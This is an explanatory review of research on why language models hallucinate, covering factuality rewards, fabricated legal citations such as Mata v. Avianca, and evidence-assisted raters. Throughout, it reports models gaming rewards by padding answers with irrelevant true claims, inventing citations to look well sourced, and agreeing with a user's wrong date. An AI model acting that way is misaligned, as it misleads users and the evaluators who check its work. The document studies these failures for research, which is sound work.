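A model can also inflate its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The researchers had expected a reward for precision to produce shorter answers. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers did reduce the number of supported facts per answer, from 23.5 to 17.5, but reinforcement learning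 that rewarded only precision raised the number to 30.0. Judges preferred the answers from that reinforcement-trained model to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

The formula helps explain this difference. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers used S/(T + 1) instead of S/T. An answer with one true claim then earns 0.5 and an answer with ten earns 0.91, so adding safe facts raises the reward even when precision is already perfect. The researchers largely fixed the problem by adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Precision rose from 45.0% before training to 68.1%, and judges preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

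Other methods add similar safeguards. Huang and Chen train on F1@100 instead of precision, and Wen and colleagues score each statement for how informative it is. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality reward with a general preference reward and a penalty for excessive length.

It is unclear how well these safeguards work outside the original experiments. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five such methods and found no substantial improvement over the original model on shared tests. They ran each method only once, with less training than its inventors had used, so the result does not show that the methods fail at full scale. But irrelevant true claims appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every model that wrote at length, including the original.

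The all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had the most encouraging result. An answer earns 1 point if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. This should favour very short answers, as the last row of the first table suggests, and it did when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. With a stronger penalty, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were false.

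### A preference or a missed error

The reward for detail is a rival explanation to verification failure only if raters would still give it when they knew which claims were false. The earlier calculation of when guessing raises the average score also applies to single claims, if leaving a claim out earns nothing. Suppose raters detect a fraction d of errors, an accepted claim earns 1 point and a detected error loses c points. Adding a claim that has a 60% chance of being true then earns 1 − 0.4d(1 + c) points on average. If c is 1, the result is positive even when raters catch every error. Such raters accept some false claims in exchange for a fuller answer, and better checking would not change their choice. If c is 3, adding the claims raises the average score only when raters catch fewer than 62.5% of errors. These raters would have rejected the claims after checking, so rewarding the claims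 is a verification failure.

FLAME's results fall on both sides of this line. Only about 30% of the facts that DPO added to biographies were correct. With perfect checking, rewarding these additions would make sense only if c were below 0.43, which means accepting more than two false claims for each true one. Few people would accept that in a biography, so it is more likely that the judging model missed or ignored errors. On the third set of questions, about 87% of the added facts were correct, so a well-informed reader could reasonably prefer the longer answers there.

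Researchers could test this directly by showing raters a short answer and a long one, recording their choice, and then showing them the same pair with the false claims marked. Raters who still choose the long answer prefer coverage, and those who switch had missed errors. A third version, with the false claims deleted, would show whether raters wanted the extra facts or just the extra length. None of these studies ran this test. The CriticGPT experiment suggests that some raters would switch, but it did not vary the amount of detail.

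The two causes also reinforce each other, because a longer answer takes longer to check. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check roughly 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, or about five minutes per claim. At that pace, a rater with 15 minutes could check only three claims, out of ten in the short answer or twenty in the long one. Adding detail therefore lowers the detection rate as well as the precision.

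The exaggeration that Singhal and colleagues found is a separate cause, because it arises in the reward model. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but they had not asked for answers twice as long, and they may not have missed any errors. Marking errors for them would not stop a reward model from learning to favor length unless it also changed how often they chose the longer answer.

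## Fabricated citations and court cases

Checking a claim in a long answer can take several minutes, but anyone with a search engine can usually find out in a minute or two whether a cited court case or journal article exists. Finding out whether it supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule that requires both checks, since filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

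Citations are a useful test of why raters miss errors because checking that a case exists is easier than checking that it supports a claim. A rater who approves a nonexistent case could usually have found the error by searching, so the likely causes are too little effort or instructions that didn't call for a search. A rater who approves a real case that doesn't support the claim may have lacked the time or legal training to judge it. If raters look citations up, training on their feedback should remove the invented ones first and leave more of the real but misused ones.

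### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca because a serving cart had struck his knee, filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They were responding to Avianca's argument that he had sued too late. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz, who did the research, first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. The answer supported his position but cited no cases. He then asked it to provide case law and to "show me more cases", and the chatbot "complied by making them up".

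Two lawyers could have stopped the brief. Peter LoDuca, who signed it, read it for style and looked up none of the cases. Schwartz searched for one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and could not find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the brief or before a later filing. He knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. But he assumed that the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up".

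One search result is enough to confirm that a case is real, but a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases. Still, when Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases, they had no trouble correctly concluding that the cases were fake. The page reference given for Varghese belonged to a different case.

Errors in the use of real decisions were harder to find. The invented Varghese opinion cited six real decisions with correct names and references, but they lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. Four of them never discussed the bankruptcy rule at issue, which a list of search results could not have shown.

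Mata's case shows that educated people with a strong reason to check can accept an invented citation when they trust the source. His lawyers were not training a model, so the case is not evidence about the labels used to train ChatGPT.

### Court decisions since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By the November count he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, and at that pace the quarter's total would reach about 200.

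Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Hallucinated material includes misrepresented cases as well as invented ones. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, in which the court imposed a $5,000 penalty, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

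Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error in incidents up to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Fabricated citations may rank first partly because an opposing lawyer can spot a nonexistent case much faster than a misrepresented one.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Falling use is an unlikely explanation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may also be checking more, and Free Law Project, the organisation Hicks writes for, builds free tools for this. But most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, and they are less likely to know how to check. None of these explanations depends on raters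 becoming more careful, because a tool that searches a case database can avoid invented cases without any change in the feedback.

### Research tools that search for cases

Legal publishers sell assistants that retrieve documents from a database before they answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of them on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

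GPT-4 without a database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison probably makes the legal tools look a little better than they are, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was also low partly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. When it did answer, it was not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

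Many of the remaining errors would go undetected if someone checked only that the cited case exists. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

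Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A reader has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Even legal experts don't always agree on the result. A fourth expert, who independently labelled 48 of the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, matched the first three experts' labels in 85% of cases. Longer answers also took more work to check, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

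The publishers have since updated these products, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. The kinds of error matter more here than the error rates. A database makes it easier to cite a real case but does not ensure that the model interprets it correctly. The tools confused a party's argument with the court's ruling, and one described a state court as reversing the Supreme Court. A rater who checked only that the cases existed would have approved many of these answers, but the misreadings look like failures of retrieval and comprehension.

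### What happens when users ask for citations

Schwartz's first prompt produced no invented cases, but his requests for case law produced several. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this effect on a large scale. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced, which an evaluator who never checks the sources can't tell from one that is.

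The study used 900 questions, split equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known works and a third were about obscure ones. The rest had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave was wrong. Twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive training stages) answered every question. They came from Tülu 3 in two sizes and from OLMo 2, another open model. None could search the web.

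Each checkpoint answered every question under four conditions:

- The question appeared alone.
- The prompt also asked for at least two academic citations.
- The prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.
- The prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

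In the post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the base models it lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. (These estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and checkpoints. The raw shares rose from 39.5% to 68.9% and fell from 15.8% to 2.5%.)

Asking for a longer answer raised the post-trained checkpoints' share to about 45%, roughly 28 points below the share when the prompt asked for citations. Users who ask for detail therefore get more invented sources even if they never ask for sources. Saying that uncertainty was acceptable cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% with the question alone to 32%.

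Base models often ignore instructions, and these three mostly stopped citing anything when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall in their case is not a sign of honesty. Across all four conditions, the OLMo 2 base model cited a source in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished model.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Unlike the other base models, it behaved much like a post-trained model, fabricating in 47.8% of its answers to the plain questions and in 71.7% when asked for citations. The reason is unknown. The result suggests that a base model that tends to cite can invent citations as readily as a post-trained one. With the added checkpoints included, the post-trained group's fabrication rate rose from 35.2% on the plain questions to 74.9% when asked for citations, almost the same increase as before.

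Reward hacking could explain that rise, but so could ordinary instruction-following. A model that has learned to do as users ask, and has no way to look up sources, will supply two citations because the user asked for two, even if no evaluator ever rewarded an invented one. The request for a longer answer rules out length as the main cause but can't distinguish between these two explanations, because in both the model responds specifically to the request for sources.

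### How reliable the count is

The size of these effects depends on an automatic check that was often wrong. A program first looked for each citation in scholarly and legal databases. A language model with web search then reviewed those the program had not confirmed. The model could run up to three searches per citation and reported about two lookups on average. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after a single lookup, compared with 32% of the academic and 23% of the medical ones.

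Naboulsi labelled 150 of the citations by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The automatic check had caught 78% of the invented citations, and 78% of those it flagged were invented. Of the 20 sampled citations that the databases had apparently confirmed, 8 turned out to be invented, so the language model reviewed another 6,852 of this kind. The headline figures include its corrections. Without them, asking for citations still raised the share for post-trained models from 31.7% to 57.2%, so the direction of the effect is secure, although its size is uncertain.

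Naboulsi did all the hand labelling, and no second person tested whether the labelling rules were clear. The language model also became more likely to label citations as invented partway through the work, though this did not seem to affect the comparison between training stages. The study's checkpoints have 8 to 72 billion parameters and include no frontier models. Current assistants, many of which can search the web, may behave differently.

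The results also cover only whether the cited sources exist. The language model was instructed not to judge whether a source supported the claim, so a real article cited for something it didn't contain counted as correct.

### When the inventions begin

For obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Checkpoints from the stages of training show that most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the share of answers with any citation, averaged from the published figures for the three original model families, and the odds of a fabricated answer relative to the base models.

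| Last stage completed | Answers with a citation | Odds of a fabricated answer, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15% | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 10.0 |
| DPO | 80% | 17.1 |
| Final stage | 80% | 17.0 |

The final stage was answer-key training for Tülu 3 and the finished release for OLMo 2. It made almost no difference to either column.

Much of the increase comes from models citing more often. The base models cited a source in only 15% of their answers, so at most 15% could contain a fabricated citation. The scoring also penalizes answers with more citations, because an answer with five has more chances to include an invented one than an answer with one.

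Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works failed. The reasoning was that a real citation exists for these works but the model has probably not memorised it, so a model trained to look well sourced would gain the most from inventing one. The increase in the odds per stage was only 9% larger for obscure works than for well-known ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints and an 83% chance with fifteen, where the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction. Inventing citations therefore looks more like part of a general habit of supplying them than a tactic for hard questions.

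### What the timing means for raters

Raters who missed invented citations while comparing these models' answers can't have caused the first and largest increase, because it came during supervised fine-tuning, before raters compared any answers. The example answers used in fine-tuning are a likelier cause, as with the birthdays that a model had never seen. A well-sourced example teaches a model what references look like and that good answers include them, even if every reference in the example is real.

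People may still have missed errors earlier. If the example answers contained invented references, whoever wrote or selected them failed to check. If another model wrote the examples, it could have passed on a habit of inventing references that it learned from its own feedback training. Naboulsi did not examine the training examples, so neither possibility can be ruled out. In both cases, though, the failure would have occurred outside the comparisons that the rater explanation is about.

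The comparison stage could still explain why the inventions persisted. If the preferences used in DPO had consistently penalised invented citations, the odds should have fallen, but they rose along with the number of citations. A preference for citations, like that of the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*, would be enough to produce both increases.

In a further experiment, Naboulsi trained a small preference model on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, without information about which citations were real. It preferred the finished OLMo 2 model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 52%, so the preference model was responding almost entirely to quantity, not to convincing names or journal titles. The experiment shows what an evaluator who counts citations would reward, but it did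 not test whether real raters behave this way.

The internal activity of the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model also carried some information about which of its citations were invented. On new questions, a simple classifier that read this activity distinguished invented citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems specific to citations. This suggests that training could have taught the model to hold back some of the invented citations, though it does not show that the model knew it was making them up.

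Penalising invented citations would not require perfect checking. Suppose a detected invention loses 1 point and leaving the citation out earns 0.3, as in the earlier calculation. At the automatic check's detection rate of 78%, and ignoring false alarms, citing a source scores better than omitting it only when the model is more than about 55% likely to be right. For most obscure works, it would do better to cite nothing. An ordinary rater or a simple program can run two or three searches per citation, so inability to check is a poor explanation for invented citations that persist after feedback training. It is a more plausible explanation for real citations that don't support the claim, and developers have tried to make those easier to check by training models to quote their evidence.

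## Giving raters search results and evidence

When a model quotes its evidence, a rater can compare the claim with the quotation instead of searching for a source. But a model that quotes a web page has usually just read it, so its answers may improve even if the rater checks no more carefully. A fair test of whether missed errors cause hallucination has to vary the evidence raters see while keeping the model's access to sources the same.

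### Four versions of one experiment

The ideal experiment would train four copies of a model on the same questions, with the same scoring instructions for the raters.

| | Rater has no evidence | Rater has evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers from memory | A: ordinary RLHF | B: only the checker can search |
| Model can search | C: rater sees the answer without its sources | D: WebGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow |

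Let h be the hallucination rate of each copy. The difference between ordinary RLHF and a system in which both sides have evidence is then

$$h_A - h_D = (h_A - h_B) + (h_B - h_D)$$

The first bracket is the effect of giving the rater evidence, and the second is the effect of letting the model search. Suppose the rate is 40% in A and 10% in D. A rate of 38% in B would mean that nearly all of the improvement comes from the model's own searching, while 15% would mean that most of it comes from better checking. Distinguishing these cases requires running B, or else C, which gives the same kind of comparison for a model that can search.

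In B, the model has to write every answer from memory, and only the rater should see the evidence. Otherwise the model may learn to state facts that aren't in its memory, as happened in Lin and colleagues' FLAME experiments.

### Models that quote their sources

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, was one of the best-known early attempts to help raters with evidence. It searched the web through a text-based browser, collected passages, and wrote an answer with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters compared pairs of answers and judged the claims mainly by whether the references supported them, so they did not have to do the research themselves. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time,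 and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

The demonstrators had used the same browser, so the 56% figure holds the search tool constant. But because it compares a model with people, it doesn't show how the model would have turned out if its raters had not seen the references.

DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, paired each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found by Google Search. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both criteria 80% of the time on selected questions that people had typed into Google, and 67% on selected questions from a Reddit forum. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

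Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from later that year, decided when to search and showed raters what it had found. Its evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. When DeepMind had people try to trick it into breaking its rules, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

These results were good for their time, and they show that a model can learn to give usable evidence with its answers. But in all three projects, the model and the rater gained access to the evidence at the same time.

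### When the quotation is genuine and the answer misleads

When GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was real and supported the answer, so a rater who followed the instructions could accept the answer.

Selective quotation is hard for raters to catch. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents colds, and the model quotes a small trial that found a benefit but leaves out a large review that found none. The quotation is accurate, so the rater would have to search independently to discover the omission, which is the work the quotation was meant to save. OpenAI's researchers warned in their work on WebGPT that a sufficiently capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. Evidence chosen by the model therefore helps raters less than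 evidence found by the rater or a separate program.

Even without any selection, a model can misread its source, as Westlaw's legal tool did when it cited a real decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. HalluHard gives an idea of how common this is. It tests models on 950 difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more, and requires them to cite a source for their factual claims. For every domain except programming, the researchers took up to five claims from each response. An automatic judge then searched the web, opened the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether they supported the claims.

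Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of both models that the researchers tested with and without it. The rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and for Opus 4.5 on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

For the research questions, the researchers separated failures in the reference itself from cases where the cited source did not support what the model wrote.

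| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed around four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's content failures but less than a third of GPT-5.2's. Content failures fell less partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Search results could show that such a paper existed and roughly what it was about, but the models had to guess at the details.

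Developers have since released stronger models, so the rates are out of date. The imbalance between the two kinds of failure matters more for rating. With search on, GPT-5.2's content failures were eight times as common as its reference failures, so a rater who only clicked each link to check that the source existed would have missed most of the errors.

HalluHard tests models that have already been trained, and its two conditions differ only in whether the model can search while it answers. It shows that many errors remain for a rater to find even when the model can search, but it doesn't test how training would change the model if the rater found them.

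### Search for the checker only

Chen and colleagues came much closer to comparing A with B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their models answered from memory throughout, and only the checker saw documents. The checker was a language model, Qwen3-32B, rather than a person.

They took real users' requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and kept those that called for checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google for each request, using a reference answer as the query, and saved up to ten web pages, dropping any request with fewer than three. During training, a program picked the eight passages from these pages that best matched each new answer. The checker read the whole answer alongside these passages and scored it 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

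Checking the whole answer at once was two to four times as fast as splitting it into claims. But an invented detail gets full marks if none of the saved pages mentions it, because it contradicts nothing in them. The pages came from a search for the reference answer, so they would often contain little about a claim that the reference answer had not made.

The researchers compared this reward with several alternatives. One was VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and calculates the share that the documents support. They used VeriScore as a reward in reinforcement learning, and to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning and pairs for DPO. Another alternative was a language model's rating of overall quality. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to everyday requests.

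| Further training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on accurate against inaccurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
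| Reinforcement learning, no contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut false claims in long answers by about two-fifths and wrong short answers by more than half. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved similarly, with error rates falling from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones. The final test was stricter than the reward in one respect, because it checked whether documents supported each claim in a long answer. The models had therefore not simply switched to made-up claims that the checker could not contradict.

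Access to evidence was not enough by itself. Fine-tuning and DPO used labels from the same kind of document check, but fine-tuning achieved almost nothing and DPO achieved much less than reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the fixed data, because both methods learned from answers the original model wrote, and even the better answer in a pair still contained errors.

The trained models kept their other abilities. Over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 and Qwen3-4B's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The researchers' rule was to stop a run once it lost more than 10% on any of these tests, which helps keep the averages up, but the VeriScore run still lost 23% on AlpacaEval. That model had drifted towards making vague statements that were safely true and adding correct facts that nobody had asked for.

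On short questions, much of the improvement came from models declining to answer. They were allowed to say "I don't know", but Qwen3-8B rarely did so before training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The published figures imply that correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When the model did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training.

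The researchers also tested the models without the option to abstain. Accuracy on PopQA hardly changed, at 20.6% after training compared with 20.2% before. The model had learned to abstain on many of the questions it was likely to get wrong, without learning new facts or forgetting old ones.

### Work that followed

An earlier, related method by Wen and colleagues uses no separate checker. The model splits its own answer into statements and compares each with Wikipedia. It labels each statement as correct, wrong or too vague to settle, with separate labels for hedged statements, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. The reward for being informative rises with each useful statement in a sentence, but by less each time, and it falls steeply for a sentence with almost no useful information.

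The models were trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA. On separate questions from the same set, Llama 3.1 8B's correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and its wrong ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1. It answered practically every question both before and after training. The same reward can instead make a model say less, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B. Its wrong facts per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but its correct ones also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of biography requests it answered dropped from 73% to 59%.

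Other rewards try to prevent the second outcome. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on calibration in long answers, compares its own method with the all-or-nothing reward and with an existing version of the VeriScore reward. That version includes terms for detail and relevance, which are meant to stop models from writing very short answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the information that a good answer to each question should cover, using a reference document when one is available, and rewards the model for covering it.

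Developers have begun to train medical models with factual rewards too. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a public results table, lists the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M3 with and without what its developer calls fact-aware reinforcement learning. The training cut the rate of refuted claims by almost half, from 4.68 to 2.45, and the rate of uncertain claims from 3.64 to 2.07. These rates are close to those of GPT-5.2, which were 2.37 and 2.78. Because the table only compares the model with and without the training, it can't show whether the gain came from what the checker saw or from how the reward scored it.

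### More errors caught, or silence made cheaper

The same doubt applies to the all-or-nothing reward. Evidence may have helped the checker catch errors that an ordinary rater would have missed. But the reward also gave "I don't know" a full point, because an answer that makes no claims can't contradict the evidence. Ordinary binary grading would have given that answer zero.

The earlier formula for when a guess pays shows how much this matters. A detected error now costs nothing beyond the lost point, so c is 0, and answering beats abstaining when

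$$p > 1 - \frac{1-a}{d}$$

where p is the chance of being right, d the detection rate and a the score for abstaining. The table compares a checker that catches 40% of errors with one that catches 90%.

| Score for "I don't know" (a) | Threshold when d = 0.4 | Threshold when d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0 (always answer) | below 0 (always answer) |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 (answering never scores better) | 1 (answering never scores better) |

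Better checking changes the decision only in the middle row. If abstaining earns a full point, the model can never gain by risking an answer, even when the checker misses most errors. The all-or-nothing reward belongs in the bottom row, and on this calculation a checker without documents would also push the model towards abstaining, but more slowly. The model keeps answering at all because it is penalised for drifting from its original behaviour.

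The documents may still have mattered. The model's biographies lost most of their false claims and hardly any true ones, so the checker must have been able to tell them apart to some extent. If it had rejected both equally often, the model would have learned to drop both. But some of that ability could have come from the checker's own memory, because the checker, Qwen3-32B, is four times the size of the larger model it was checking.

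Chen and colleagues tested three variations on their reward. They turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50%, counted the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and had the checker rate accuracy from 0 to 10. Each version led to a worse balance between accuracy and usefulness than the all-or-nothing reward. With the second, for instance, the model padded its answers with irrelevant true statements. All three changed the scoring but kept the documents, so they show that scoring matters when the evidence stays the same. Chen and colleagues did not run the reverse test, which would keep the all-or-nothing rule and the same checker but remove the documents. If hallucination fell just as far in that test, evidence would not be the reason for the reward's success.

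One of their comparisons bears on this question, although they ran it for another purpose. When they built pairs for DPO, they required the two answers to differ in length by less than 10%, so that the model would not learn to prefer one length over another. Shortening answers could therefore earn little reward. False claims in long answers still fell by 8.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.5 for Qwen3-4B, which looks like an effect of the factual labels. The larger model's drop is about a third of what the all-or-nothing reward achieved with it, but DPO is also a weaker method here, so we can't attribute all of the remaining two-thirds to the model saying less. On short questions, where the model can change little except whether it answers, DPO lowered the error rate by only 3.4 points for the larger model and 0.2 for the smaller.

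Wen and colleagues changed the judge but kept the scoring formula and documents the same. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite as the judge, the trained Qwen model made 20.7 wrong statements per biography. With Llama 3.1 8B, it made 17.7, while correct statements stayed at about 20.7. So changing the judge can reduce errors without reducing correct statements. But the model also answered fewer requests under the second judge, 66% compared with 71%, and the judges rated informativeness as well as truth, so the difference may not come entirely from how many errors each judge caught.

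They also compared two ways of giving the model verdicts produced by the same procedure. When they added up the verdicts on all the statements and gave the model one total per answer, Llama's average accuracy over three tests rose from 0.639 to 0.647. When they attached each verdict to the statement it concerned, accuracy rose to 0.686. If this holds for human feedback, a rater who finds an error may waste much of the effort by recording only which answer was better. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters did mark hallucinations separately, but OpenAI didn't train the reward model on those marks. Chen and colleagues succeeded with a single mark for the whole answer, which suggests that the finer detail isn't always necessary.

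To separate the two readings, researchers could vary the evidence and the score for abstaining independently. The experiments with answer keys have already done half of this. They kept the checker near-perfect and changed only the score for "I don't know", and hallucination rose or fell with that score. The other half would fix the score at a middle value, such as 0.7, and give documents to one checker but not to the other. According to the table, the models trained with these checkers should hallucinate at very different rates. If they hallucinated equally often, it would be hard to argue that missed errors are an important cause, at least for short questions. For long answers, researchers would also have to compare answers with the same number of claims, so that neither model could gain by saying less.

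In every experiment that gave documents only to the checker, the checker was a language model. Human raters may use evidence differently. The experienced programmers who reviewed ChatGPT's code could run it and consult manuals, but they still missed most of the planted bugs. A version of the experiment with human raters would therefore need to plant known errors among the answers and count how many each group caught. Otherwise, if evidence made no difference to the trained model, nobody could tell whether better checking had failed to help or the raters had never read the documents.

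## Whether hallucination is an alignment failure or a capability failure

A hallucination is an alignment failure if the model could have done what the user wanted but did something else, and a capability failure if it could not have done it. Catching an error helps only if the model could have answered differently. A rater who spots a wrong birthday can steer the model towards "I don't know", or towards the right date if the model has stored it. But if the model has not stored the date, and nothing inside it distinguishes this question from the ones it gets right, the rater's verdict can do little to improve its answers.

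### The Codex test

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, offers a usable test. Suppose the user would prefer output A and the model gives B. The model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

1. It is capable of giving A.
2. It is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

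A model is "capable" here if careful prompting, a little fine-tuning or direct changes to its internals can bring out the ability, provided the technique does not add the ability. The test doesn't require any intention to mislead.

The researchers applied the test to programming bugs. They placed three worked examples before each problem, and Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap was larger in bigger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could evidently do better, and the researchers assumed that brief fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction, so they called it misaligned. The buggy examples might instead have made Codex less able to write correct code, which would be a capability failure. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training data was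 full of similar bugs.

Applying the test to facts takes some care, because any assistant can produce the words "I don't know", but producing them for the right questions is hard. Users generally want an answer if it will be right and an admission of ignorance if it will be wrong. The test's second condition therefore requires self-knowledge, the ability to tell which questions the model can answer and which it can't.

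The table applies the test to four ways of getting someone's birthday wrong.

| The model's position | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the date and cannot tell | It gives a made-up date with the same confidence as dates it has learned | Capability failure |
| Lacks the date and can tell | Its probability spreads over hundreds of dates, but it names one anyway | Alignment failure |
| Has the date but retrieves something else | It gives the birthday of the person's better-known brother | Alignment failure if it could also tell that the date was wrong, otherwise unclear |
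| Has the date and says otherwise | The user insists on a wrong date, and the model agrees | Alignment failure |

The boundary between alignment and capability failures is blurred, since a model may recognise its ignorance on some questions and miss it on others. The two conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for misalignment, so a model that does not meet them may still be misaligned.

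### What early models could tell

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models of the time, most of which had only been pretrained, could judge what they knew. In one experiment, a model answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when it put that probability above 50% than they were overall.

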